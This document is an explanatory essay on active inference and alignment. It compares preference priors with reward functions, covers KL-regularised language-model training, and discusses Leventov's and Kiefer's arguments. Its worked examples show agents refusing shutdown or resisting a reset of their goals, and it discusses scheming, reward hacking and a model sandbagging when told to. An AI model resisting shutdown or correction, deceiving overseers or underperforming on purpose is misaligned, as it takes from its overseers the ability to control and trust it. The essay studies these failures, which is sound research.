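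VERSES had funded the white paper and employed many of the people who worked on these simulations. Its withdrawal leaves the timetable without its main sponsor, four years before shared intelligence was due. The company may have failed for reasons unrelated to its science, and its researchers deserve credit for publishing the work on echo chambers and self-doubt. Research on belief sharing has continued, including the multi-robot paper of September 2026.

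## The case that encoding preferences as priors leaves the alignment problem unchanged

The two robots at the dock could share every other belief and still want different things, because each had its own preference prior, which somebody had to write. A deflationary view of active inference holds that a preference prior is a reward function in different notation, so anyone who can't write a good reward function will have just as much trouble writing a good prior.

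### From a reward to a prior and back

Suppose a designer has a reward r(o) for every observation and wants a preference prior that ranks the observations in the same order. The prior's values must be positive and sum to one. Taking the exponential of each reward makes it positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to one:

P(o; C) = exp(r(o)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(r(o)/β)

The positive number β, called the temperature, sets how sharply the prior favours high rewards. Taking logarithms reverses the step:

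r(o) = β ln P(o; C) + β ln Z

The last term is the same for every observation, so the designer can drop it without changing which plan has the highest expected reward. Converting a prior into rewards requires every probability to be above zero, because ln 0 is minus infinity and any outcome the prior rules out would carry an infinite penalty. Converting rewards into a prior requires Z to be finite, which it always is when there are finitely many observations with finite rewards. A commenter on *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy* calls utilities and distributions "isomorphic", except for utilities that grow too fast.

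Supporters of active inference accept the translation between priors and rewards. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* uses the same method for states, and its appendix says that log priors can be interpreted as reward functions "and vice-versa". Rewards add up over time, so the prior over a whole sequence of states is the product of the priors for each step.

The reward alone doesn't determine the temperature. Doubling every reward leaves a reward maximiser's choices unchanged but sharpens the preference prior. Suppose the heating controller's designer gives a warm room a reward of 5 and a cold room a reward of 0. The table shows the risk of each plan, in nats, at three temperatures.

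| β | Preferred probability of "warm" | New heater (always works) | Old heater (works 4 times in 5) | Heating off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.506 | 2.896 |
| 2.28 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.044 | 1.033 |
| 10 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.074 | 0.213 |

A reward maximiser always takes the new heater. The active inference agent does so only while β is below about 2, and at β = 10 it prefers leaving the heating off to using the heater that always works. A designer who starts from a reward must therefore also choose β. Writing down probabilities directly sets β too, perhaps without the designer noticing.

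The translation also carries over the designer's mistakes, such as leaving out the electricity bill or rewarding "warm" readings when the user wants a warm room.

### What the translation leaves over

Expected free energy over observations is minus the expected log preference, minus the expected information gain. Replacing the log preference with r(o)/β − ln Z and multiplying through by β shows that the agent picks the plan with the highest value of

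E[r(o)] + β × (expected information gain)

Translating the agent's objective into reward gives the expected reward, which an ordinary reward maximiser pursues, plus an extra term. When the sensors are exact, the information gain equals the entropy of the forecast, so the agent scores plans higher when their outcomes are less predictable. If the preferences are over hidden states, the extra term is β times the entropy of the forecast states minus the ambiguity.

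This entropy term shrinks as the preferences sharpen, but it still breaks ties in the limit. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* proves that, among plans with the same maximal expected reward, the agent chooses the one with the highest entropy over future states minus ambiguity. The paper describes this as keeping options open. That description seems generous, because the same term made the warehouse robot vary its temperature among four equally good settings, which gave it no additional options.

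The extra term leads the agent to make choices at β = 2.28 that no reward for thermometer readings can reproduce. Expected reward is linear in the chance of warmth, so the best of the three plans is always the one with the highest or lowest chance, unless all three tie. The agent instead prefers the plan with a 0.8 chance to those with chances of 0.3 and 1. A designer could reproduce this preference with a reward only by letting the reward depend on the agent's own forecast, for example by using r(o) − β ln Q(o | π).

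All of this is consistent with the deflationary view. The extra term has the same formula whatever the agent is for, and nothing in it refers to what people want. An agent built to heat a house and one built to flood it would get the same credit for the same information. The term can affect how an agent pursues its goal, which helps in the maze with the cue and makes things worse in the warehouse with a preferred rate of harm, but it can't correct the goal.

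### Where the model keeps its values

Reinforcement learning researchers have their own way to express reward as probability, called control as inference. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, compare it with active inference. In control as inference, the agent's model has an extra yes-or-no variable for each time step, which means "this step was optimal":

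P(optimal | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

Here s is the state and a is the action. The designer first shifts the rewards so that none is above zero, since a probability can't exceed one. The agent assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions would explain that. The log of the probability that a step is optimal is its reward, so the inference favours actions with high expected reward. If the agent has no prior habits, it also gets credit for varying its actions.

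This method requires the agent to assume that it can influence the world only through its actions. Otherwise it can explain the success it presupposes by assuming favorable conditions, which leads to plans that depend on luck.

An active inference agent also assumes success and works backwards, but it has no extra variable. Its preferences are a biased prior over observations. This difference explains where the information gain comes from. The agent's score is the average of ln Q(s | π) − ln P̃(o, s), where P̃ is the biased model, and there are two simple ways to build that model:

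- With the bias in the prior over observations, P̃(o, s) = P̃(o) × Q(s | o, π). The score becomes the average of ln Q(s | π) − ln Q(s | o, π) − ln P̃(o). The first two terms together average to minus the information gain, and the last is minus the log preference.
- With the bias in the likelihood, P̃(o, s) = P̃(o | s) × Q(s | π). The forecast of states cancels, leaving the average of −ln P̃(o | s) and no information gain.

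Millidge, Seth and colleagues show that the second version gives the objective that control as inference uses when the agent can see the state directly. An agent's curiosity therefore depends on which factor of its model the designer biases. In their account, control as inference supports only random exploration, while active inference directs exploration towards what the agent doesn't know.

Millidge, Seth and colleagues also find a drawback of active inference compared with control as inference, though they leave open which method is preferable. Control as inference keeps an accurate model of the world strictly separate from the agent's goals, while active inference mixes the two and so, in their words, "loses a degree of freedom". Keeping them separate looks better for alignment, because someone could then replace a bad goal without changing what the agent believes. The newer planners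 by Kouw's and Nuijten's groups recover much of this separation by multiplying in the preference prior as an extra factor, which brings them closer to control as inference in that respect.

### Wanting and expecting

A defender could object that there is nothing to translate, because a true active inference agent has no values apart from its expectations. Friston's 2010 review, *The free-energy principle*, treats value and surprise as complements, so an outcome is valuable to the extent that it is unsurprising. If so, the agent would have no separate preferences for a designer to get wrong.

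Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues argue in *The utilitarian brain* (2023) that encoding preferences as prior beliefs can't account for how people make decisions. People often act because of outcomes they think are unlikely. A routine cancer test will probably find nothing, yet doctors choose tests that rarely miss a cancer, even if this means more false alarms. People have died for political causes that had almost no chance of winning. A student who expects to fail an exam may study anyway.

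The medical case shows why one number isn't enough. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has the cancer, and missing it is 500 times as bad as a false alarm. A doctor should order further tests whenever the probability of cancer is above 1 in 501. That threshold depends only on how bad each error is, while the patient's probability of cancer depends only on the evidence. A cheap cure for late-stage cancer should therefore change the threshold but not the probability.

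Hemmatian and colleagues consider the reply that evolution has made people "expect", in some deeper sense, to be healthy or to be the kind of person who gets good grades. They answer that a person's desire for such a state can still differ from their expectation of it, and that stretching "expect" this far makes the theory almost untestable.

They exempt models that include an explicit preference distribution, which covers most of the agents that engineers build. But this exemption supports the deflationary view, because the preference distribution in those models serves as a utility function. Nobody has to specify an agent's preferences if they are just its learned expectations, but the agent may then work to preserve a traffic jam that everyone hates. If its preferences are separate from its expectations, someone has to specify them or find a way for the agent to learn them.

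### Language models already aim at a preferred distribution

Developers of language models were using a version of this idea well before the 2022 white paper. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method from 2019, people compare pairs of texts, a reward model learns to predict which text they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to score highly. Training on that score alone tends to damage the language model, a problem that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If one text has the highest reward, the best policy is to produce that text every time. This is undesirable even if the reward is perfect, because a language model should be able to write more than one thing. Researchers have observed less fluent and less varied text in translation, summarisation, story generation and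 programming.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Writing π for the trained model, π₀ for the original and x for a text, the objective is

J = E_π[r(x)] − β KL[π ‖ π₀]

Collecting the terms inside one average gives

J = β ln Z − β KL[π ‖ π*], where π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Since β ln Z doesn't depend on the trained model, the best the model can do is match π*. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as evidence, and π* as the posterior. In active inference terms, training minimises risk, with π* as the preferred distribution.

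Suppose a model's replies to a question are curt 70 per cent of the time, helpful 25 per cent and insulting 5 per cent, with rewards of 0, 1 and −3. At β = 0.5, the target distribution is about 27 per cent curt, 73 per cent helpful and 1 in 20,000 insulting. At β = 0.1, it is 99.99 per cent helpful. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the single helpful reply with the highest reward.

To support their reading, Korbak and colleagues note that maximising reward without the divergence penalty ruins the text, while generative distributional control gets results comparable to training with the penalty. That method matches a target distribution but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that the matching accounts for the success, and they name active inference as a framework that generalises the idea. The connection is not a coincidence, since Christopher Buckley worked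 on this paper, the paper comparing active inference with control as inference, and the white paper.

Their reading supports active inference as a way of describing good training methods, but it undermines the claim that a preferred distribution is a new route to alignment. Korbak and colleagues say training can fail in two ways: the target distribution may not capture what people want, or the trained model may not match the target. The mathematics of divergence applies to the second failure. The first is the alignment problem, and the target still depends on a reward model that is only a proxy for human preferences. In two of the studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, the people whose comparisons train the reward model agreed with each other only 68 and 72 per cent of the time.

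The resemblance to active inference has limits. The language model's target is a distribution over its own outputs, which it controls, while an active inference agent's target covers observations that depend on the world. The language model's objective also doesn't reward it for gathering information. The entropy term makes a language model's writing more varied, which people generally want, but it would make the warehouse robot vary in whether it hurts someone. Whether variety is good depends on what varies, so the designer also has to specify where it is acceptable.

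Real training also only approximates the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. It also expresses doubt that the exact Bayesian result holds for early stopping, or for the step-by-step limits built into a standard training algorithm. These observations date from February 2023, so they are a poor guide to how companies train their models in 2026. Under the formula, as a developer weakens the penalty and β approaches zero, π* concentrates on the texts with the highest reward, and training becomes plain reward maximisation again.

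### Whether the notation matters

In the white paper, Friston and colleagues reverse the deflationary argument by treating Bayesian reinforcement learning as a special case of active inference, with reward as the one precisely preferred outcome. This works if the agent receives its reward as an observation. But they also write that value is "just the (log) preference for an outcome", and a reward function can grade outcomes as finely as a prior can. Active inference adds the information gain. A reinforcement learning researcher could allow rewards that depend on the agent's beliefs, and then claim that active inference is the special case. Neither claim makes it easier to decide what the agent should want.

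A better reply is to accept that preference priors and rewards are equivalent, but argue that a designer might make fewer mistakes with the prior. Roman and Arabic numerals express the same whole numbers, yet long division is much easier with Arabic ones.

Some goals are easier to write as distributions. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear but should otherwise behave as before. The designer sets the probability of every text that contains a swear word to 0 and rescales the rest. If the insults in the earlier example were the only replies with swear words, the new distribution would be 74 per cent curt and 26 per cent helpful, which keeps the original ratio. Expressing the same goal as a reward requires an infinite penalty for swearing. Other goals are easier to write as rewards. A delivery company probably knows what a late parcel costs it, but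 would have to choose a temperature to convert that figure into a preferred probability of lateness.

The case for the prior is weaker when it comes to learning. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* describes agents that treat reward as an observation and count how often each state produces it. The counts also reflect the agent's confidence. One reward in two visits and fifty in a hundred give the same estimate, but the agent is much less sure of the first and has a reason to revisit that state. This is useful, and other Bayesian methods in reinforcement learning do something similar. However, the designer has already specified which observation counts as reward, so the agent learns which states produce reward but not what to prefer.

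An agent that has to learn what people want faces the same difficulty whether preferences are written as reward functions or as prior beliefs. If there are finitely many outcomes, every reward function that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer could use to explain a person's behaviour has a matching preference prior, so the observer has just as many explanations to choose from.

Researchers have measured few of these differences, though the loss of fluency and variety under pure reward maximisation is well documented. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* cites studies in which active inference agents collected reward about as well as reinforcement learning agents or better, though not always. They did markedly better in environments that kept changing. In one of these studies, Sajid and colleagues compared an active inference agent with a Bayesian reinforcement learner that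 acted on random draws from its beliefs. The two behaved similarly when the preferences were over outcomes, and both looked for information when the researchers removed the reward. The paper says that how such approaches differ in theory and practice "remains largely unexplored".

These studies measured how well agents performed and explored once they had a goal. The grid experiment by Torresan and colleagues is more relevant, because it showed that writing the same goal in four ways led to different behaviour. But all its agents used active inference, and a reward designer might have seen similar differences by spreading rewards over the grid or adding intermediate targets.

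In a direct test, experimenters would give two groups of designers the same task in plain language and ask one group to write rewards and the other to write preference priors. They would then convert the rewards and priors into one notation, run them on the same planner with the information term switched off, and ask the people who set the task which agents did what they had meant. If the term were left on, any advantage for the priors could come from the agents' curiosity rather than from how the designers wrote the goal.

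## The case that self-maintaining agents would acquire goals of their own

Roman Leventov, the independent researcher who hoped that shared models would lead to shared goals, has also argued that an active inference agent would pursue some goals that nobody had written down. The deflationary view, by contrast, assumes that an agent has only the goals somebody gave it.

His 2022 argument concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Whether its designer wants an agent to cure diseases or sort parcels, the agent will usually do better if it stays switched on, keeps its goals unchanged and gains money, computing power and influence. A capable agent might therefore come into conflict with people over these things even if no one asked it to.

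Leventov says an active inference agent resists surprising disturbances from its environment, either by predicting them or by moving somewhere predictable and agreeable. The theory doesn't specify how far ahead the agent should look. He thinks the intuitive answer is its whole lifetime, which for software may have no end. Expected free energy summed over an endless future is infinite, so the agent can't minimise it. It can still make progress by learning to plan accurately further ahead and by getting better at carrying out its plans. Since these abilities help with almost any goal, Leventov equates minimising expected free energy with instrumental convergence.

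The infinite total is not a serious obstacle, since the heating controller, for example, can compare its plans by their average score per night. But more foresight wouldn't help the controller, because tonight's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's room. An agent seeks to improve its own abilities only if its model represents them as something it can change and improving them would lower its score. Both conditions are likely to hold for a very capable agent with a hard task, but the formula doesn't guarantee either.

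### Believing that one minimises free energy

Leventov also worries that an AI with the prior belief that it is a free-energy-minimising agent could in some situations favour that belief over the alignment priors its designers had encoded. He suggests that humans implicitly hold such a prior about themselves, and that it acts as a preference about what kind of agent to be. Leaving the prior out of an AI might not help, because he thinks a sufficiently intelligent agent would probably form the belief by reading the literature, or even without it.

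However, reading changes what an agent predicts, while the agent ranks plans against a separate preference prior. A controller that read Friston's papers would therefore learn about itself without coming to want anything new. Even a preference for being a free-energy minimiser would not affect which plan it chose if every plan satisfied that preference equally, because the preference would add the same risk to each.

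The belief becomes dangerous if the agent takes it to mean something that could turn out false, such as "I keep myself running". Suppose the agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.999 to still running and 0.99 to obeying a shutdown order. Obeying then has a risk of 6.92 nats and refusing 4.61, so the agent refuses.

In some designs, forecasts do become preferences. Alex Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, points out that active inference doesn't require a separate preference distribution. Suppose an agent without one has run for n days without a break and uses Laplace's rule of succession, which assigns a probability of 1/(n + 2) to being off tomorrow. The surprisal of shutdown would be 2.5 nats after ten days and 6.9 nats after a thousand. The agent would come to prefer running because it had always run, much as the robot in the earlier example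 preserved a traffic jam because the driver expected one. Leventov's worry is well founded for such agents.

### Two things called active inference

In a later post, *The two conceptions of Active Inference*, Leventov distinguishes active inference as an architecture from active inference as a theory of agency. Engineers build the architecture, which combines approximate Bayesian inference, planning as inference and a preference prior. The theory is a physical account of agents in general that also sets an ideal for them to meet. People trivially conform to the theory because they are organisms, but their brains may or may not implement the architecture.

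The post claims that "normative Active Inference exactly equals instrumental convergence", where "normative" refers to the theory. It also concedes that the theory, in its most general form, doesn't specify where preferences come from. The claim therefore applies to a particular machine only if that machine behaves as the theory prescribes. Using the architecture doesn't guarantee this. The heating controller, for example, has all the parts of the architecture but makes no plans to acquire anything.

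The theory draws on the free energy principle, which fits anything that persists, including a rock, which can last a very long time without trying to. In the discussion below his post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the principle therefore can't imply anything about an organism that might have been false. The principle would apply even to an organism that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings and had no need to learn about them. A commenter who defends active inference replies that even a rock "learns" about its surroundings, since its temperature serves as an estimate of the temperature outside.

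Leventov accepts much of this in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*. He defends the principle as a general framework, but doubts that it is a theory of agency in itself, because its recent formulation covers only beliefs about the present. Active inference adds preferences about the future and a tendency to act on them, which he treats as extra assumptions "merely inspired by" the principle. He sees some evidence of a natural link between the two in DishBrain, an experiment in which neurons grown in a dish appeared to learn the game Pong within five minutes. He would be surprised if the link didn't extend to artificial neural networks, but this is a conjecture that experiments would have to settle.

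Philosophers have drawn the same distinction for living things. Van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, argues that scientists use the models that the principle ascribes to organisms, and that the organisms themselves do not. On that view, an organism's "expectation" of surviving is part of the scientist's description. Nave, in *A Drive to Survive*, explains that the principle represents self-preservation as keeping to the same "most likely" pattern of activity, and argues that the purposive behaviour of living systems goes beyond this.

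As a description of things that persist, self-evidencing therefore does not imply that a particular agent will or will not resist shutdown, because the description stops applying to an agent once people switch it off. But selection could still make resistance common among the agents that persist. Suppose 1 per cent of a company's agents happen to resist being switched off, always successfully, and each year the company tries to switch off a random half of those still running. If it adds no new ones, 91 per cent of the agents still running after ten years will be resisters. This would happen whether or not the agents minimised free energy.

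### Switching off the heating controller

For an engineered agent, the answer depends on how its model scores the time after shutdown. Suppose the owner wants to switch the heating controller off for 30 nights. If it stays on, it will use the old heater every night. The table gives total expected free energy in nats, where lower is better.

| Treatment of the nights after shutdown | Staying on | Being off | The agent prefers |
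|---|---|---|---|
| The agent still scores the room, which is warm 3 nights in 10 | 1.3 | 31.0 | Staying on |
| The total stops at shutdown | 1.3 | 0 | Being off |
| "No reading" is an outcome with preferred probability 0.001 | 1.4 | 207.2 | Staying on |
| "No reading" is an outcome with preferred probability 0.6 | 28.8 | 15.3 | Being off |

In the first case, the agent prefers to stay on because that lets it keep the room warm. The robot built on Asimov's laws learned to protect itself for a similar reason. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, but a reward maximiser rewarded for keeping the room warm would also prefer to stay on.

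In the second case, the agent prefers shutdown. Risk and ambiguity can't be negative when there are finitely many outcomes, so another night of operation can never lower the total. If the designer subtracted one nat for every night of operation, staying on would score −28.7 and the agent would resist shutdown, but its choice of heater wouldn't change. Similarly, the constant that drops out when a designer converts rewards into a preference prior doesn't affect the choice between plans of equal length, but it can determine whether the agent prefers to keep running when some plans end early.

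In the third case, the agent's objective includes a preference for survival. In *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025), Kiefer notes that an agent's destruction affects its motivation only if the agent associates destruction with a high cost or a low reward. He considers homeostatic objectives, which keep important variables close to target values, as a possible way to make AI less single-minded. Since a system would probably move far from those targets before it was destroyed, a designer who chose such an objective for this purpose could also lead the system to "want" to avoid death.

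In his companion paper on intrinsic motivation, Kiefer finds the same dependence on modelling in agents that try only to keep their future actions and states as varied as possible. In experiments, these agents avoided death because the researchers had modelled it as a state with no further variety. But Kiefer argues that if death means an agent dissolves into its surroundings, it should have more entropy than life and attract such an agent. He attributes the "survival instinct" of active inference agents to the high free energy of departures from their preferred states.

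A designer might try to solve the problem by giving the agent a preference for obeying shutdown orders. If the preferred probability of refusing is 0.01, refusing adds 4.6 nats more than obeying. In the first case in the table, each night off adds 0.99 nats more than a night on, so the agent refuses any shutdown that it expects to last five nights or more. For it to accept a year's shutdown, the preferred probability of refusing would have to be about 10⁻¹⁵⁷. The long lifetime in Leventov's argument matters most here, because a single penalty for disobedience counts for less the further ahead an agent looks.

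Making the agent indifferent is also difficult. If the preferred probability of "no reading" is about 0.49, being on every night and being off every night score the same. But the agent prefers to match the distribution, so it would rather leave it to chance and be off about half the time.

### Keeping options open

The best mathematical support for Leventov comes from a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes:

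empowerment = max I(A; O)

Here A is a sequence of actions, O is a later observation, and I is their mutual information, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose A. An agent that can reliably bring about any of four observations has an empowerment of ln 4, or about 1.386 nats. An agent that is off can't influence anything, so its empowerment is zero.

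Kiefer cites an earlier result that empowerment is a special case of active inference when all plans are equally risky. An active inference agent whose preferences didn't distinguish between its plans would therefore have a reason to keep its options open, which includes staying switched on. This is close to Leventov's claim.

However, the condition is hard to meet. If refusing a shutdown order adds 4.6 nats of risk, 1.386 nats of empowerment is too little to offset it. The result also relies on generalised free energy, which rewards the agent for spreading its choice over several plans. An agent that takes the plan with the lowest expected free energy doesn't get that reward.

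Curiosity could give an agent a reason to stay on, since it learns nothing while off. If the agent wants to learn about a fixed set of facts, the information it can expect to gain is limited, to at most 69 nats for a hundred independent yes-or-no questions. But an agent that also gets credit for resolving uncertainty it has created, as the controller does with the unreliable heater, can gain half a nat every night for as long as it runs.

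### Kiefer's case that software wants nothing

Kiefer has the opposite worry in his essay on deep alignment. He argues that digitally simulated agents have no motivation of their own, and he includes agents that minimise free energy even though VERSES funded his work. He uses "deep" alignment to mean alignment in what moves an agent to act, which requires the agent to value something.

According to Kiefer, life is self-sustaining movement and change, entropy measures how open that change is, and knowledge constrains the change. A computer can store knowledge easily, since any physical trace can serve as a code, but a desire has to originate action. In living things, he argues, small random fluctuations combine to produce variation in what the whole organism believes and does. A digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations to keep its code reliable. Kiefer compares it to a sign made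 of flaming letters, where the message lies in the shape of the letters but the fire could burn in any shape.

On this account, an agent can only really value things if the physics of its hardware carries out its cognition. Kiefer calls this a strong form of "mortal computation", in which the software can't outlive the hardware. Digital systems can grow more powerful by copying knowledge easily between machines, but mortal systems can't. Kiefer welcomes the consequence that an AI can't easily have both limitless scale and sophisticated agency.

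He thinks agents that lack real motivation will be prone to reward hacking, which means finding ways to score well that their designers didn't intend. People do something similar when they take drugs for pleasure, but he regards addiction as a pathology in humans. An agent that only pursues reward has no reason to do anything else, and he expects reward hacking to increase as such agents become more sophisticated.

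Kiefer also thinks this is a reason to doubt that these systems would become successful "Machiavellian agents" by themselves. A clever agent might work out how to rewrite the system that controls it, but it would have to judge the rewrite by its existing objective, which gives it no reason to change how the program interprets that objective.

### Harm without desire

An agent can do harm without valuing anything. The warehouse robot that preferred a plan with a 1 per cent chance of hurting someone had no feelings about people. Kiefer himself expects agents without real desires to hack their rewards, and a capable reward hacker would often benefit from deceiving the people who could stop it.

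His argument about rewriting also gives a reason to expect scheming. People who worry about scheming usually have in mind an agent that hides its goals so that nobody will change them. An agent that judges every change by its present objective has grounds to resist changes made by other people. Suppose the heating controller's owner plans to turn the room into a cold store by resetting the preferred probability of warmth to 0.1. After the reset, the controller would leave the heating off. Under its present preferences, that would add 0.99 nats a night, the same as a shutdown, so a controller that foresaw the reset would have the same reason to prevent it.

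Deception doesn't seem to require unusual hardware either, since GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when OpenAI's testers told it to. Someone with bad intentions could give a similar instruction, and the system wouldn't need any desires of its own to carry it out.

It is also unclear what difference the hardware would make to behaviour. If an engineer replaced the heating controller's software random number generator with one that used electrical noise, the controller would still choose the old heater 43 per cent of the time and respond to shutdown orders as before. Kiefer accepts that this would be only a first step, because in living things the whole system depends on its hardware. His claim might still be true of what it takes to value something, but people deciding whether a machine is safe need to know what it will do.

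### Agency that is open to change

The later sections of the essay describe agents that are not bound to preserve themselves. Kiefer argues that every part of a living thing's control system can in principle change. People can change their habits and use meditation to alter how they direct their attention, and he cites evidence that even innate fear responses can undergo lasting change. He suggests representing this openness as some imprecision at the highest levels of an agent's model, so that the agent has no prior certainty about what will or should happen.

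Kiefer holds that life's basic tendency is towards free movement, and that an organism's attachment to its present form is secondary. He calls selfishness a "learned behavior" of life and says that maintaining a narrow structure at all costs is characteristic of cancer. An agent could give up its present form without rejecting life, because dying is also a kind of change. He connects this to Aristotle's view that a virtuous person isn't dominated by any one passion, and to Zen warnings against clinging too strongly to particular principles.

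This shows at most that an agent needn't have an overriding drive to survive. Kiefer accepts that much of what living things do maintains their particular forms, and that they avoid pain and death because these would take them away from the states their models favour. A living machine would also have a particular form to maintain, and might resist shutdown as hard as an animal resists being killed.

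An agent can also be open to change without being open to correction. If its values are flexible, it could give up its wish to survive, but it could just as well give up its concern for people. Humans already have the kind of agency Kiefer describes, and some of them lie, scheme and seize power.

He acknowledges that, on his account, even plankton are deeply aligned with humans. Agreement on particular values also depends on acting at a similar scale and, for matters such as politics, on a similar culture and history of learning. Entropic motivation, as he calls it, is therefore necessary for genuine alignment but doesn't guarantee such agreement. He also accepts that machines with real motivation could be self-interested, though he thinks people could at least try to instil values in them, as they do in each other through culture and education. He advises against creating complex synthetic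 life without "extremely good reason".

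## Wrong preference priors and preferences that drift with learning

An active inference agent acts on its preference prior, which may be wrong. Suppose the heating controller's designer meant to set the preferred probability of "warm" to 0.9 but typed 0.1. The controller would read the thermometer and forecast each heater's effect correctly, but leave the heating off. Cold mornings wouldn't lead it to correct the preference, because it uses observations to revise its beliefs about the room and compares the preference only with its forecasts.

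An agent that also learned its preferences could escape from a wrong one. It could also lose a right one.

### Sound inference from a bad model

*Optimal inference with suboptimal models* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) similarly argues that psychiatric patients may reason perfectly well from an unusual model of the world, so that the fault lies in the model. It cites complete-class theorems, which imply that any behaviour a loss function can describe is optimal under some set of prior beliefs. If so, knowing that an agent's inference is optimal doesn't rule out any harmful behaviour.

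They illustrate this with a game in which players hold an offer of between 9 and 35 pence and can wait for 80 pence, at the risk of losing everything. Each game lasts four or eight rounds, and waiting becomes less promising with each round. On average, an offer of 20 pence is worth risking if the chance of getting 80 pence is above 25 per cent. A player who puts that chance at 40 per cent will wait and one who puts it at 10 per cent will accept, and neither has made an error of inference. When the researchers fitted a model to each player's choices, they found that players with more prior confidence in their plans waited longer.

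*Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, a 2014 review, treats this flexibility as a problem for psychiatry. Any behaviour fits optimal inference under some priors and utilities, so an observer can't easily tell a strange model from broken inference, although some conditions, such as drug-induced psychosis, very likely do involve broken inference. Engineers are better placed than psychiatrists because they can read a small agent's preferences directly from its tables. That would catch a typing error, but it helps less when a number looks right and means something in the agent's objective that the designer didn't intend.

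### A reasonable goal that rewards ignorance

The grid experiment by Torresan and colleagues includes an example of this. The agents could choose among 256 sequences of four moves, six of which reach the far corner. They could see which tile they were on but had to learn what each move did.

The agents that did best had hard goals and a separate target for each step, called goal shaping. Agents with soft goals and shaping took longer to learn, and some still failed in several episodes after the seventeenth. Without shaping, soft-goal agents reached the final tile slightly more often than hard-goal agents over the whole experiment, 15 per cent of the time against 14.2. With ten agents of each kind, such a small difference is weak evidence that soft goals work better.

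The reason the unshaped agents got worse after they had learned to succeed is more surprising. Torresan and colleagues trace it to the risk term, which came to be lower for plans the agents had rarely tried. As a rough calculation, suppose a hard goal gives the far corner a preferred probability of 0.99 at every step and splits the remainder equally among the other eight tiles. A route that the agent knows will reach the corner passes through three other tiles first, each with a risk of 6.68 nats, which brings the route's total to 20.1 nats. If the agent has no idea where another route leads, its forecast is spread evenly over all nine tiles. The risk is then only 3.75 nats a step, or 15.0 over the same four steps, so the agent prefers this route to the one it knows will succeed.

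The designer wanted the agent to reach the corner, but repeating a single target at every step makes the agent prefer to be there from the start. No route can achieve that, and a vague forecast matches the target more closely than an accurate one. Setting a separate target for each step fixes the problem, and the known route then has a total risk of 0.04 nats.

Soft goals, which Torresan and colleagues suggest as another way to limit the error, make it worse in this calculation. If each step away from the corner halves a tile's preferred probability, the known route has a risk of 8.6 nats and the unknown one 1.2, so the gap grows from 5.1 nats to 7.4. A much harder goal works only if each of the other tiles has a preferred probability below about one in seven million. Two other parts of the design softened the effect in the experiment. The agents' planning also penalised plans that fitted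 their experience badly, and the agents chose the move with the most support across all plans instead of following the single best plan, which helped because many failing routes begin with a correct move.

The unshaped agents learned more about what their moves did by wandering, so Torresan and colleagues think these agents might cope better if something blocked a path. A designer who knows a good route can write it into the prior, but the agent will then know little else if that route turns out to be wrong.

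### Beliefs that confirm themselves

In the grid, the agent found untried plans attractive because it knew little about them. False confidence has the opposite effect and can last longer. Some active inference researchers call the result a bad bootstrap, in which a poor early model leads an agent to act in ways that never expose the model's errors.

Suppose the heating controller starts with the mistaken belief that the new heater works one time in four, with the confidence it would have after seeing one success and three failures. With the usual preference of 0.9 for warmth, the new heater has a risk of 1.191 nats and the old heater has a risk of 0.044 nats. The controller therefore uses the old heater and never learns that the new one always works.

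The expected free energy can include a term that rewards learning about the model's parameters. But one trial of the new heater would bring only 0.10 nats of expected information about its reliability, too little to offset the 1.15-nat difference in risk. A controller that always took the best-scoring plan would therefore never try the new heater and would keep its false belief indefinitely. If it instead sampled plans in proportion to exp(−G), it would try the new heater about one night in five and soon correct the belief.

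This error is in the agent's beliefs, so gathering evidence could correct it, whereas no amount of exploration will correct an error in a fixed preference prior. The two errors can look the same to the owner, who in both cases sees a controller that doesn't use a working heater.

### Whether a divergence penalty limits the damage

Developers of language models also train towards targets that are partly wrong. Many of them rely on the divergence penalty described earlier to limit the consequences, because the learned reward is more likely to be accurate close to the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when this works. They write the learned reward as

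U = V + X

where V is the true value of a text and X is the error.

The answer depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some other policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the original. To construct it, they pick a very high reward t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, where c is a constant. The average reward rises by roughly c or more. The divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t, and with a heavy tail this bound approaches zero as t grows.

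For example, suppose the original model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, so a reward above 10,000 has a one-in-a-trillion chance. Raising that chance to one in a thousand adds about 15 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.020 nats from the original model. If the chance fell as e^(−t) instead, adding 15 to the average would require a KL divergence of at least 12.2 nats.

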